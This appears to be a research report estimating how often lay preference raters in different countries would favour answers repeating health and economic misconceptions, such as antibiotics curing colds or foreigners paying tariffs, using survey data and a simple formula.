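| Childhood vaccination risks outweigh benefits (Edelman 2026) | 26% | 54% | – | – | 41% | 19–54% | 2.8 |
| Electric cars are as bad as petrol cars (Ipsos 2025) | 38% | 38% | 31% | 23% | 25% | 19–58% | 3.1 |
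| Too late to do anything about climate change (Ipsos 2026) | 21% | 62% | – | 20% | 22% | 17–62% | 3.6 |
| Raw milk is healthier (Edelman 2026) | 21% | 51% | – | – | 60% | 14–60% | 4.3 |

The false beliefs about scientific consensus and homicide are common almost everywhere, and so is overestimating the number of immigrants. Even the countries with the fewest believers have many, so a developer can expect to find these beliefs in nearly any pool of raters.

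The false belief about raw milk is much more common in South Africa and India than in the other 11 countries, where between 14% and 32% hold it. The belief that it's too late to act on the climate is unusually common in only one country, India. In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026), a survey of 31 countries, 62% of Indians agreed with it, and the next-highest figure was 37%, in Thailand. Without India, the ratio between the highest and lowest countries would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. The myth about electric cars varies by region, with five European countries at 50% or more and much of Latin America below 30%.

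Childhood vaccination falls in between. In nine of the 13 countries, 25% to 31% of people hold the false belief. The share is lower in Japan and higher in Indonesia, South Africa and India. A developer who moved rating work from the US to Brazil or Germany would hardly change the share of raters who hold the belief, but moving the work to India would double it.

The ratio depends on which countries a survey includes, and the gaps in coverage are large. None of these surveys covers Kenya, Nigeria or Bangladesh, and South Africa is the only African country in any of them. Using South African figures for Kenyan raters would be a guess. Edelman's health questions also don't cover the Philippines or Colombia.

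The share of people who don't know can also affect how often a country's raters would prefer a false answer. In Japan only 14% believe that raw milk is healthier, but 52% don't know. In the US 21% believe it and 26% don't know. With the usual one check in five and 5% error rate, the formula predicts that Japanese raters would prefer the false answer 33% of the time and American raters 28%. Japan's figure is higher because more people there are undecided, and the formula assumes that they choose at random. If they do, ranking the two countries by belief alone would put them in the wrong order.

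### Adjusting a national figure for age and education

Raters are mostly young and educated, so myths popular with retired people should be rare among them. But young people are more likely to believe the Edelman claims, so a national figure probably understates the share of raters who believe them.

When a survey reports belief by group, we can estimate the belief share for a rater pool by multiplying each group's share by the fraction of the pool's labels that the group supplies, then adding up the results. The same calculation works for the undecided share.

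Edelman has published these breakdowns only as averages across the 13 countries. They can still be used to correct a national figure if roughly the same pattern holds within each country. The method is to calculate from the averages how a pool with the raters' ages would differ from all respondents, then apply the same proportional change to the country's own shares.

| Raw milk is healthier (13-country averages) | True | Don't know | False |
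|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| Aged 18–34 | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Aged 35–54 | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| Aged 55 or over | 19% | 33% | 48% |
| Without a university education | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| With a university education | 28% | 26% | 46% |

Suppose that people aged 18 to 34 supply 60% of a pool's labels, people aged 35 to 54 supply 35%, and older people supply 5%. The expected share of believers is then

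0.60 × 37 + 0.35 × 29 + 0.05 × 19 = 33.3%

This is 1.19 times the 28% for all respondents. The same ratio is 0.92 for "don't know" and 0.95 for "false". If graduates supply 75% of the labels, the corresponding ratios for education are 1.00, 0.97 and 1.03.

Adjusting a country's figures means multiplying its three shares by both sets of factors, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. This changes the US shares from 21%, 26% and 53% to 25%, 23% and 52%, and India's from 51%, 13% and 36% to 56%, 11% and 33%.

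Nearly all of the change in belief comes from age. The method does not correct for whether people read English, pass a vendor's screening test or choose to do online piecework, because neither company reports belief by these factors.

### Raw milk in an American, an Indian and a mixed pool

Now take a set of misconception pairs in which one answer recommends raw milk as healthier and the other explains why pasteurised milk is the better choice. The calculation compares a pool of American raters, a pool of Indian raters, and a mixed pool in which each country supplies half of the labels. It rests on these assumptions:

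1. The two national publics believe what Edelman's respondents said they believe.
2. The raters have the ages and education described above, and the 13-country patterns hold within both countries, with age and education acting independently.
3. Raters in both countries check one claim in five, and 5% of those who check still pick the false answer.
4. Raters notice the claim, and the undecided choose at random.
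5. The two answers are equally well written.

With the unadjusted American figures, the formula gives

0.8 × (0.21 + 0.26/2) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.28

| Pool | Believe / undecided, national | False answer preferred | Believe / undecided, adjusted | False answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US | 21% / 26% | 28% | 25% / 23% | 30% |
| Half US, half India | 36% / 20% | 38% | 41% / 17% | 40% |
| All India | 51% / 13% | 47% | 56% / 11% | 50% |

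Raters' country matters far more than their age and education. Switching from American to Indian raters raises the chance that the false answer wins by about 20 percentage points, while adjusting for age and education raises it by two or three. But that adjustment is enough to bring the Indian pool to an even split, and a reward model trained on evenly split data would learn almost nothing about whether raw milk is healthier.

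The prediction for India depends heavily on nearly every assumption. Edelman gives a margin of error of 4.1 points for each country, so the true share of Indians who hold the belief could easily be 47% or 55%. The age adjustment may count the effect of youth twice, since Edelman's Indian sample probably already leans young. Some respondents may have been thinking of fresh milk they boil at home, a common practice in India that also kills germs. These last two points suggest the real figure is lower than 50%.

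The result could change in either direction depending on how raters check the answers. If no raters checked, the adjusted pools would prefer the false answer 36% of the time in the US, 49% in the mixed pool and 62% in India. The calculation also assumes that checking works equally well in both countries. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 46% of Indians and 36% of Americans said they trust their own experience and research more than scientists' explanations when deciding whether a fact is true, so Indian raters might stick with the myth more often after looking it up.

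List-style formatting also makes raters more likely to prefer an answer, by about 0.64 in log-odds according to the earlier estimate. If only the false answer had this formatting, raters would prefer that answer 45% of the time in the American pool, 56% in the mixed pool and 66% in the Indian pool. Better formatting would therefore be enough to make raters favor the myth in the mixed pool, but not in the American pool.

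Kenya and the Philippines have no figure for raw milk, so for a pool of raters there, we can only run the formula for all 13 countries that have one and report the range. With the national shares and the same rate of checking, the results go from 26% with Mexico's figures to 55% with South Africa's.

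## Health misconceptions that lay raters are likely to reward

False health claims differ widely in how many people believe them. Most people reject or doubt famous ones, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism. But many people hold other false beliefs without knowing that they are disputed. The best-documented example is the belief that antibiotics work against viruses. Survey figures suggest that with lay raters, who have no medical training, answers that repeat famous myths usually lose, while answers that repeat the less recognized errors come much closer to winning.

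### Famous vaccine myths

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 on four false claims about vaccines. One claim was about mRNA vaccines, a type that includes some COVID-19 vaccines. Respondents could call each claim definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. KFF offered no "don't know" option, and 1% to 3% gave no answer.

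| Claim | Definitely true | Probably true | Probably false | Definitely false | False answer preferred (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 4% | 22% | 39% | 33% | 23–29% |
| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 8% | 19% | 34% | 39% | 23–29% |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 4% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 21–31% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 3% | 14% | 38% | 44% | 15–25% |

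The last column gives a range because the poll can be read in two ways. The lower figure counts both "true" answers as belief and treats only the people who gave no answer as undecided. The higher figure counts everyone who said "probably" as undecided. With one claim in five checked and a 5% error rate after checking, the two results for MMR and autism are

0.8 × (0.26 + 0.02/2) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.23

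0.8 × (0.04 + 0.63/2) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29

The false answer about autism loses by a wide margin on either reading. On the second, it would win half of the comparisons only if undecided raters picked it about 91% of the time.

Other polls on vaccines and autism find very different levels of belief, largely because they let people say they don't know. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 13% called the claim true and 19% were not sure. WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 16% believed it and 38% were unsure. The formula gives 19% for the Annenberg survey and 29% for the Gallup poll, close to the range from KFF's figures.

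Polls of parents offer a rough test of the formula's weakest assumption, that undecided people split evenly. Patient Care Online (2025) reports a survey in which 9% of parents believed the MMR claim and 48% said they didn't know enough to say. If the undecided split evenly, 33% would favour the claim when forced to choose. KFF's May poll, which did force a choice, found that 36% of parents called the claim definitely or probably true. The two figures are close, although the surveys worded the claim differently. The match is weaker for adults in general, where the same method gives 23% and 35% from the polls with a "not sure" option, against KFF's 26%.

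Some groups are more likely than the general public to believe these myths. KFF found that 35% of adults who turn to AI tools for health advice at least weekly leaned toward the autism claim, compared with 20% of those who never do. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine, 57% did. A rater pool made up entirely of those parents would prefer the false answer 57% of the time if they checked nothing, but less than half the time (47%) if they checked one claim in five.

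People who hold one of these beliefs are more likely to hold the others. In the Edelman survey, about 8% of adults called all four claims true, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the beliefs were unrelated. A group of 20 busy raters will therefore probably include one or two people who would call all four true.

### Quiet errors about antibiotics

Antibiotics kill bacteria but don't work on viruses, which cause colds and flu. CIDRAP, the infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a meta-analysis of 227 studies in 98 countries, with 322,492 participants. About 73% of participants knew that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, but only 42% knew that they don't work on viruses. In a similar 2015 review, the second figure was 46%, so a decade of awareness campaigns seems to have achieved little.

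The table below combines figures from that analysis with national ones. The figures for Thailand, Italy, Turkey and Greece come from *Antibiotic Use in Communities*. The EU figure comes from a survey that Euronews (2023) reported, and the French one from Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*.

| Place | Illness in the question | Knew antibiotics don't work | False answer preferred (formula) |
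|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Viruses | 7% | 38–75% |
| Bangladesh | Viruses | 13% | 36–71% |
| Thailand | Cold and flu | 32% | 28–56% |
| All 98 countries | Viruses | 42% | 24–47% |
| Italy | Viruses | 46% | 23–44% |
| European Union | Viruses | 50% | 21–41% |
| France | Flu | About 60% | 17–33% |
| Turkey | Common cold | 64% | 16–30% |
| Greece | Common cold | 74% | 11–22% |

The ranges are wide because these surveys give only the share who knew the right answer. The low end applies if everyone else was undecided, and the high end if everyone else believed the error. The truth is probably nearer the high end. In an older survey of 12 countries, reported in the European Food Safety Authority's *Public perception of the risks associated with antimicrobial resistance (AMR)*, 47% knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, 44% got it wrong and only 9% said they didn't know. That works out at 40%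 for the false answer.

About 63% of people in Japan aged 15 and over thought antibiotics could cure viral infections, according to The Japan Times (2023). The false answer should therefore win at least 51% of the time with Japanese raters, and up to 66% if everyone who didn't share the belief was undecided.

Bangladesh matters more for existing datasets, because at least four InstructGPT contractors were Bangladeshi. A separate study there, *Public knowledge, attitudes, and practices (KAP) regarding antibiotics use and antimicrobial resistance*, also found that over 90% of respondents did not know that antibiotics don't work against viral infections. Contractors who read English and hold degrees will be better informed, but nobody has measured by how much.

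The belief that antibiotics can kill viruses looks much less common in the US. CIDRAP's *Despite awareness of drug resistance, misconceptions about antibiotic use remain* covers an online survey of 2,101 adults in southwest Virginia, in which 15.9% agreed with it and 11.9% were unsure. The formula gives 18%, about the same as for the vaccine myths. In the survey, 82% of people with a college degree gave the right answer, compared with 55% of people with some college or less.

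However, about 81% of the same Virginians expected an antibiotic at least some of the time for a sore throat or bronchitis, which viruses usually cause. Some of those expectations are reasonable, since bacteria cause a minority of sore throats. But people who know that antibiotics don't kill viruses may not apply the rule to their own illness, and chatbot users are more likely to describe a sore throat than to ask about the rule. An auditor who relies on survey answers about the rule could underestimate how often American raters would reward responses that recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

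### Three more errors that many people share

The false belief that antibiotics cure colds and flu is even more common. In the 98-country analysis, only 35% of people knew that antibiotics don't speed up recovery from either. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* describes a 2015 World Health Organization (WHO) survey of 9,772 people in 12 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa and Mexico, in which two-thirds believed that antibiotics cure colds and flu. If two-thirds of raters believe this, the false answer wins at least 54% of the time.

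An error about antibiotic resistance is even more common. Resistance means that bacteria have changed so that the drug no longer kills them, but in the WHO survey, 76% thought it meant that the patient's body had become resistant. *The impacts of knowledge and attitude on behavior of antibiotic use* cites this figure and reports that most of its own Chinese respondents made the same mistake. The formula puts the false answer at 62% or more. The error matters because someone who makes it has little reason to worry about catching resistant bacteria from another person. In France the share was much lower, at just over 25%, although 41% of French adults had never heard of antibiotic resistance.

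The other widespread error about vaccines, that it is healthier for children to space them out, is far more popular than the claim about autism. In an autumn 2026 update, KFF (2026) found that about half of US parents believe it, while the other half said that no strong evidence supports it. If nobody was undecided, the false answer gets 41%, well above any of the four famous myths. Spacing out injections sounds cautious, and a parent can favour it while accepting vaccines in general. A rater might therefore reward an answer that suggests a slower schedule without seeing it as anti-vaccine.

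### A choice between two chatbots in Bangalore

Surveys measure what people believe, and the formula only estimates how they would judge answers. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) had people choose between answers. In July 2024 they recruited 200 adults on a large campus in Bangalore, India, whose staff included researchers and engineers as well as guards, cooks and drivers. Participants were about 30 years old on average, and roughly 70% were men. About half had studied no further than grade 12, and the rest had at least a bachelor's degree.

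The researchers worked with two local doctors to write pairs of chats about three illnesses. In each pair, the patient described the same symptoms and the chatbot reached the same correct diagnosis, so only the treatment differed. One chatbot recommended treatment that followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended the treatment that patients in India commonly receive.

| Patient | Accurate advice | Customary advice | Explanation added for the second group |
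|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Paracetamol if the fever passes 100°F, steam, rest, fluids | Antibiotics for five days, steam, rest, fluids | Antibiotics treat bacterial infections, unlike the common cold |
| Child of 18 months with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug | The drug works quickly but is not recommended under the age of two |
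| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Painkiller tablets when the pain is severe, good food and sleep | A paracetamol injection today, good food and sleep | An injection is possible but recommended only in acute cases |

The first 100 people saw screenshots of WhatsApp conversations with the accurate chatbot and the customary one, and said whose advice they would accept. Of the 100, 54% chose the customary chatbot for at least two of the three illnesses, which the researchers counted as preferring it. The abstract says a majority rejected the accurate advice, but 54% was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

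The gap between education groups was clearer, with about 72% of the less educated group preferring the customary chatbot, compared with 36% of graduates. At those rates, if graduates supplied three-quarters of the labels, 45% of labels would still favor the customary chatbot, so the accurate one would win only narrowly.

A second group of 100 compared the same customary chatbot with one that gave the accurate advice plus a sentence or two of explanation, which the researchers call a context-aware nudge. This time 85% preferred the accurate chatbot. Individual choices are closer to what a preference dataset records, and their shares can be calculated from the published breakdown. Participants chose the customary advice about 55% of the time when the accurate advice came without an explanation and about 25% of the time when it came with one. That is a drop of roughly 1.3 in log-odds, about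 twice the advantage from list-style formatting.

It also agrees with the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which bare corrections scored much worse than corrections with reasons. But the customary chatbot gave no reasons. Some participants said that simply including a reason made the accurate chatbot more credible, so a false answer with an equally fluent reason might have narrowed the accurate chatbot's advantage. The type of addition matters too. CIDRAP's *When it comes to inappropriate antibiotic use* reports that framing the issue around social norms did not by itself change people's intentions.

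The study has other limits as evidence about raters. The researchers recruited whoever was available on one campus, read the chats aloud to people who were not comfortable reading, and did not pay participants. They also asked which advice people would accept, while a paid rater usually judges which answer is better. A rater might recommend the accurate answer to a stranger and still want the antibiotics for themselves.

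The results allow a rough comparison of lay and clinical judgment, because practising doctors helped decide which advice was right. Lay participants sided with the doctors in about 45% of individual choices when the chatbot gave no reasons, and about 75% when it did. A fuller comparison would have clinicians and lay raters score the same answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also measure disagreement about accuracy separately from disagreement about tone, because disagreement about tone doesn't show who holds a misconception.

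### What draws a lay rater to the false answer

When the Bangalore participants explained their choices, they most often complained that rest is not a treatment. One said that people can rest by themselves, so a visit that ends without a tablet wastes time off work. Another said, "Action is better than doing nothing." This preference for action would favour the false answer whenever the accurate advice is to wait and the false advice is to take something. It should matter less for vaccine myths, where the accurate answer recommends doing something and the false answer usually advises against it.

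HealthDay's *More Than A Quarter Of Americans Fib To Get Antibiotics, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 28% of nearly 1,000 US adults surveyed had exaggerated or invented symptoms to get antibiotics. Alistair Thorpe, who led the research, said that "being told to just rest and wait is a hard thing to do". Adults aged 18 to 33 were three times as likely to have done this as those aged 65 and over. Since raters are mostly young, their age may offset some of the benefit of their education.

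Past experience also supports the error, because colds get better by themselves and anyone who took antibiotics for one has seen them appear to work. Participants in Bangalore called antibiotics "a guarantee" and said their own doctors always prescribe them for fever. Only two of the 100 people in the first group mentioned, as a reason for choosing the accurate chatbot, that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

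Many participants also preferred a chatbot that sounded confident. They described the customary chatbot as brief and decisive, like a busy doctor, and one said that offering the patient options made the accurate chatbot hard to take seriously. Yet the two chatbots used the same style apart from the treatment, so participants who called the customary chatbot smarter, more human or more empathetic were probably reacting to the prescription. If raters score helpfulness, empathy and accuracy separately, a misconception could therefore raise all three scores, and a reviewer who saw high empathy scores might wrongly conclude that tone explained the raters' preference.

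The evidence on reassurance is more indirect. In the HealthDay survey, people who felt their doctor didn't take their symptoms seriously were twice as likely to misrepresent them. A chatbot answer that opens with "you don't need medicine" could also make people feel that their symptoms aren't being taken seriously, and one Bangalore participant said such an opening seemed like a scam. An accurate answer that first acknowledges how bad the symptoms feel might do better, but the Bangalore study did not test that.

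### Whether raters defer to medical consensus

A rater judging a misconception pair sees the correction beside the false answer. Someone who vaguely thinks antibiotics cure colds may accept the medical view on reading it, in which case survey figures would overstate the problem. In the second Bangalore group, a single sentence of explanation persuaded most people, which supports this objection. So does the tendency of crowdworkers in the study by Sharma and colleagues to prefer corrections.

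The Annenberg survey included something close to a misconception pair. Its researchers asked people whether their own view was closer to the American Academy of Pediatrics' position that studies have repeatedly found no credible link between vaccines and autism, or to a softer wording, adopted by US health officials in 2025, that studies have not ruled out a link. Of those asked, 55% chose the paediatricians' statement, 18% chose the officials' wording and 27% were unsure.

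However, reading the consensus does not seem to have converted many doubters. If the unsure people had split evenly, 32% would have sided against the consensus, more than the 23% the formula predicts from the same people's answers to the direct question, assuming that nobody checks. The comparison is loose, because the rival statement was milder than a flat claim that vaccines cause autism and a government agency backed it. Still, it gives no sign that the consensus persuades unsure people when it appears without further explanation.

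Raters who defer to medical authority can also favour the myth that antibiotics treat viral infections, depending on which authority they have in mind. In the Virginia survey, 83% trusted their doctor's or nurse's advice about antibiotics. Raghunath and colleagues cite research in which up to 88% of Indian doctors said they prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. A patient who trusts such a doctor has good reason to find the myth more authoritative than the correction. One participant asked, "How can we judge a doctor's advice?" and said they would take an injection if the doctor said so.

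Deference is therefore likely to help most where local doctors already follow the guidelines and the chatbot explains its correction. It should help least when the chatbot says "rest and drink fluids" without explaining why, especially if the rater's own doctor would have written a prescription.

### Eight health claims, ranked

The table ranks eight false claims by how often raters would prefer the false answer, under the same checking assumptions. One claim, that antibiotics work against viruses, appears three times because belief in it varies so much from place to place. Where a survey didn't report how many people were undecided, one end of the range assumes that nobody was, and the other assumes that everyone who didn't state the belief was. For the four claims in KFF's May poll, the figures in brackets count everyone who answered "probably" as undecided.

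The predictions apply to rater pools that match the surveyed public, and their order is more reliable than the exact numbers. The top two rows are based on a 2015 survey, but knowledge of antibiotics has changed little since then, which suggests that the rows are not badly out of date.

| Rank | False claim | Who answered | Belief share | Undecided share | False answer preferred | Likely outcome |
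|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antibiotic resistance means that your body has become resistant | Public in 12 countries, 2015 | 76% | Not reported | 62–71% | Myth wins |
| 2 | Antibiotics cure colds and flu | Public in 12 countries, 2015 | 67% | Not reported | 54–68% | Myth wins |
| 3 | Antibiotics work against viruses | Japan, reported 2023 | 63% | Not reported | 51–66% | Myth probably wins |
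| 4 | Spacing out vaccines is healthier for children | US parents, 2026 | About 50% | About 0% | 41% | Myth loses narrowly |
| 5 | Antibiotics work against viruses | 12 European countries, undated | 44% | 9% | 40% | Myth loses narrowly |
| 6 | mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | US adults, 2026 | 24% (4%) | 3% (66%) | 21–31% | Myth loses |
| 7 | COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | US adults, 2026 | 27% (8%) | 1% (54%) | 23–29% | Myth loses |
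| 7 | MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism | US adults, 2026 | 26% (4%) | 2% (63%) | 23–29% | Myth loses |
| 9 | The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | US adults, 2026 | 17% (3%) | 1% (53%) | 15–25% | Myth loses |
| 10 | Antibiotics work against viruses | Southwest Virginia | 16% | 12% | 18% | Myth loses |

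## Economic errors where the public and economists disagree

An auditor can check health claims against medical guidelines, but the closest substitute in economics is to ask many economists the same question and see whether they agree. On some questions the public disagrees with them by a wide margin. The formula from the first section implies that lay raters would prefer answers that repeat the popular belief for several economic questions, though not for any of the four vaccine myths in KFF's poll. But some of these economic beliefs may be partly right, and others are opinions about fairness, so an auditor has to examine what each one claims before counting anyone as wrong.

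### How far apart the two groups are

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compares how two groups answered 19 questions about economic policy. The first was the University of Chicago business school's panel of 41 economists at leading US universities. The second was a representative sample of about 1,000 US households, surveyed by phone in several rounds between December 2011 and December 2012. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the groups.

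One of the widest gaps was over "Buy American" rules, which require the federal government to buy American goods. About 76% of the public agreed that such rules "have a significant positive impact on U.S. manufacturing employment", and 9% were uncertain. Only 11% of the economists agreed, while 31% were uncertain or had no opinion. Under the usual assumptions about checking, the formula predicts that 65% of the time, raters would prefer the answer that agrees with the public.

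Political leanings explain little of this gap. The economists were more liberal than the public and trusted markets more. When Sapienza and Zingales compared them only with Democrats who trusted markets, the average gap shrank to 30 points, and the gap on "Buy American" didn't shrink.

Telling people what economists think did not help much either. In another round of the survey, interviewers introduced three questions by saying that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement. Agreement that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars rose from 23% to 26%, and agreement that Americans are better off with NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, rose from 46% to 51%. Agreement with the experts on whether investors can predict stock prices fell from 55% to 43%. Adding "most economists agree" to a chatbot's correction may therefore do little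 to persuade people.

### Price gouging and greedflation

The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, describes a newer comparison. Researchers showed ten recent statements from the same panel to 100 members of the public recruited through Prolific. Sievertsen and Smith (2024) describe the same project in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?* and report that they surveyed Americans in mid-2023.

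The gaps were largest on two statements. The first was that a ban on price gouging, or charging far more than usual in an emergency, would serve the US economy well. The ban would cover "an excessive price during an exceptional market shock" and apply to companies with revenues above $1 billion. The second was that greedflation, in which powerful companies cause inflation by raising prices because they can, was a significant factor behind US inflation at the time.

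| Statement | Economists with a view | Agreed, of those | Public with a view | Agreed, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on price gouging would serve the economy well | 70% | 7% | 40% | 80% |
| Greedflation is a significant factor in inflation | 74% | 12% | 50% | 66% |

The 80% and 66% figures count only people with a view, so they aren't belief shares. The belief share b is the fraction of people with a view multiplied by the fraction of those who agreed, and the undecided share u is the fraction without a view.

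Price gouging: b = 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, u = 0.60, b + u/2 = 0.62

Greedflation: b = 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33, u = 0.50, b + u/2 = 0.58

Only about a third of the public held each belief. Yet if no raters checked the answers and the undecided split evenly, raters would prefer answers that repeat these beliefs 62% and 58% of the time. With the usual rate of checking, they would prefer them 51% and 47% of the time.

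However, the paper by Sievertsen and Smith gives different numbers for what appears to be the same group of 100 people. In the paper, 74% had a view on price gouging, and 88% of those agreed. On greedflation, 84% had a view, and 79% of those agreed. That makes b + u/2 equal to 0.78 for price gouging and 0.74 for greedflation, or 63% and 60% with checking. Neither publication explains the difference. The paper's numbers look more plausible, because 77% and 78% had a view on these two statements in its main survey of 3,027 people, although those people also saw an economist's opinion beside each statement. Answers that repeat the two beliefs come out clearly ahead on the paper's numbers and close to even on the earlier ones.

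The main sample also resembled a typical rater pool. About 71% had a degree and only 7% were 65 or over, so the figures need little adjustment for age and education.

### Why these claims are more exposed than vaccine myths

Most Americans leaned against each of the vaccine myths in KFF's poll. The two economic claims have either many more supporters than those myths or many more undecided people, depending on which set of numbers is right.

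The undecided may not split evenly, either, because someone who has never thought about greedflation has still seen prices rise and probably dislikes some large company. If 70% of the undecided sided with the ban on price gouging, the first set of numbers would give 60% with checking instead of 51%.

Checking also helps raters less with economic claims, because a rater who looks up greedflation will find politicians and commentators on both sides, whereas one who looks up vaccines and autism soon finds health agencies and large studies. If raters who checked still picked the greedflation answer half the time, instead of 5% of the time, the first set of numbers would give 56% instead of 47%. Nobody has measured this error rate for economic claims.

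Sievertsen and Smith showed each person in the main survey one economist's view of each statement, with the economist's name, university and photo. On average, this moved people's answers toward the economist's. The effect was relatively strong for price gouging, but there was no effect for greedflation.

### Higher interest rates and inflation

Central banks raise interest rates to reduce inflation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so people and companies spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Many people believe that higher rates increase inflation.

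For *What Households Think Monetary Policy Does* (2026), Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues asked more than 25,000 US households what would happen over the following year if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unexpectedly changed its interest rate. Most answers about borrowing costs, unemployment and share prices matched what economists expect. But about two-thirds of people said a higher rate would raise inflation, most often reasoning that companies would charge more to cover their borrowing costs.

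Australians gave similar answers. Central Banking's *Most Australians think higher rates cause inflation* reports that 59% of respondents to a survey by the country's central bank thought higher rates would raise inflation, 27% thought the opposite, and 14% were unsure. With these shares, the formula gives 54% for the false answer. The Business Times' *Inflation remains top concern for Australians* (2026) puts the share who answered correctly at 25%, and says the bank has surveyed 9,000 people over three rounds.

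Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva found in *People's Understanding of Inflation* that this belief leads people to support cutting interest rates to reduce inflation. Raters who share this view could reward a chatbot for recommending rate cuts, when the standard response to inflation is to raise rates.

Still, Grigoli and colleagues note that inflation data often show prices rising in the first year after a rate increase, a pattern economists call the price puzzle. Their question was about that same year, so some of the two-thirds may have answered correctly.

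Mortgages are another reason for doubt. In The Point's *The RBA's own survey finds most Australians think rate rises worsen inflation* (2026), Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute, a think tank, points out that Australia's main inflation measure leaves out mortgage payments. That measure peaked at just under 8% at the end of 2022, while a separate index for working households, which includes mortgage payments, peaked at almost 10% in mid-2023. A homeowner with a mortgage who says that higher rates raise the cost of living is describing a real increase in their own costs.

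Economists also disagree about how much rate increases achieve. De Grauwe (2026), in *The ECB's Costly Illusion*, argues that central banks raised rates too late in 2021–23 to have caused the fall in inflation, and attributes the fall to fuel prices. If so, the increases did little, but that does not support the belief that they made inflation worse.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems with a more specific claim, such as "after a few years, higher interest rates leave consumer prices rising faster than they otherwise would". Fewer people might agree with this claim, so the 59% figure could overstate how many hold the belief.

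### Who pays a tariff

A tariff is a tax on imports. In a January 2026 survey of 2,203 US adults, two in five described a tariff as a fee that foreigners pay, and nearly half described it as a tax on foreign products that Americans buy (Manak and Smith, *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*). The belief that foreigners pay is one of the few popular economic claims that researchers have tested directly. Manak and Smith cite one study that found nearly 100% of recent US tariffs had passed through to import prices, and another that found American companies and consumers paid 90% of the cost.

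If about one person in eight had no view, the formula gives 38% for the answer that foreigners pay tariffs. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 56% called a tariff a tax on what Americans buy, so a pool of educated raters would do somewhat better. Belief also differs by party, so the raters' political makeup matters too.

The exact wording of a false claim makes a big difference to how many raters prefer it. *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (Jo, 2026) describes an April 2025 survey in which 82% of Americans expected the new US tariffs to raise inflation. An answer denying that tariffs raise prices would therefore get at most about 15% of the preferences, even if everyone else agreed with it. The claim that foreigners pay the tariffs would do better, since some people probably believe both that foreigners pay and that prices will rise.

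The question "who pays a tariff?" can also mean either who hands over the money or who ends up poorer. Legally, the importer hands over the money. In February 2025, the Hoover Institution asked 1,645 Americans who is responsible for paying when goods cross the border, and support for tariffs depended on the answer. An auditor should ask about one meaning or the other.

Stantcheva and Tham (2025), in *The 2025 US Tariffs*, offer a good model for a questionnaire. They asked 1,505 Americans to define an import tariff in their own words, then asked separately about its effects and about which policies people wanted. They found gaps in understanding and large differences by political affiliation. Their design lets a researcher see whether someone who supports a tariff has misunderstood it or accepts the cost.

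The table compares the main claims under the usual assumptions about checking. The ranges for price gouging and greedflation come from the two published sets of numbers. For US households and interest rates, the top of the range is the figure we would get if everyone who didn't state the belief was undecided.

| Claim | Public | Believe | Undecided | Answer repeating it preferred | Main doubt about calling it false |
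|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy American" rules significantly raise factory employment | US, 2011–12 | 76% | 9% | 65% | Almost a third of economists had no firm view |
| Higher interest rates raise inflation | US, reported 2026 | About 67% | Not reported | 54–68% | Prices may rise in the first year |
| Higher interest rates raise inflation | Australia, reported 2026 | 59% | 14% | 54% | Mortgage payments do rise |
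| A ban on price gouging would serve the economy well | US, 2023 | 32% or 65% | 60% or 26% | 51–63% | It is a recommendation |
| Greedflation is a significant factor in inflation | US, 2023 | 33% or 66% | 50% or 16% | 47–60% | Economists' opinion is the main evidence |
| Foreigners pay US tariffs | US, 2026 | 40% | About 12% | 38% | Little, if the question is who bears the cost |

### Patterns behind the errors

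Surveys cover only a few claims, so an auditor also needs some idea of which other claims raters are likely to get wrong. *Why we cannot have nice things* (2013), an economist's post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, summarises earlier research by Bryan Caplan. Caplan found that the public was more pessimistic than economists, more hostile to foreigners and business, and fonder of projects that create work, even after he allowed for income, education and ideology.

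People may mistake a policy's aim for its effect. "Buy American" rules are meant to create American jobs, and bans on price gouging are meant to protect customers, so an answer that describes the aim can sound like evidence that the policy works. None of these surveys tests this explanation directly, and people don't always make the mistake. *What Do Americans Believe About Food Tariffs?* (Schaefer and Davidson, 2026) asked 1,170 grocery shoppers to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The claim that tariffs protect American jobs averaged only 2.47, although protecting jobs is one of the main reasons politicians give for tariffs.

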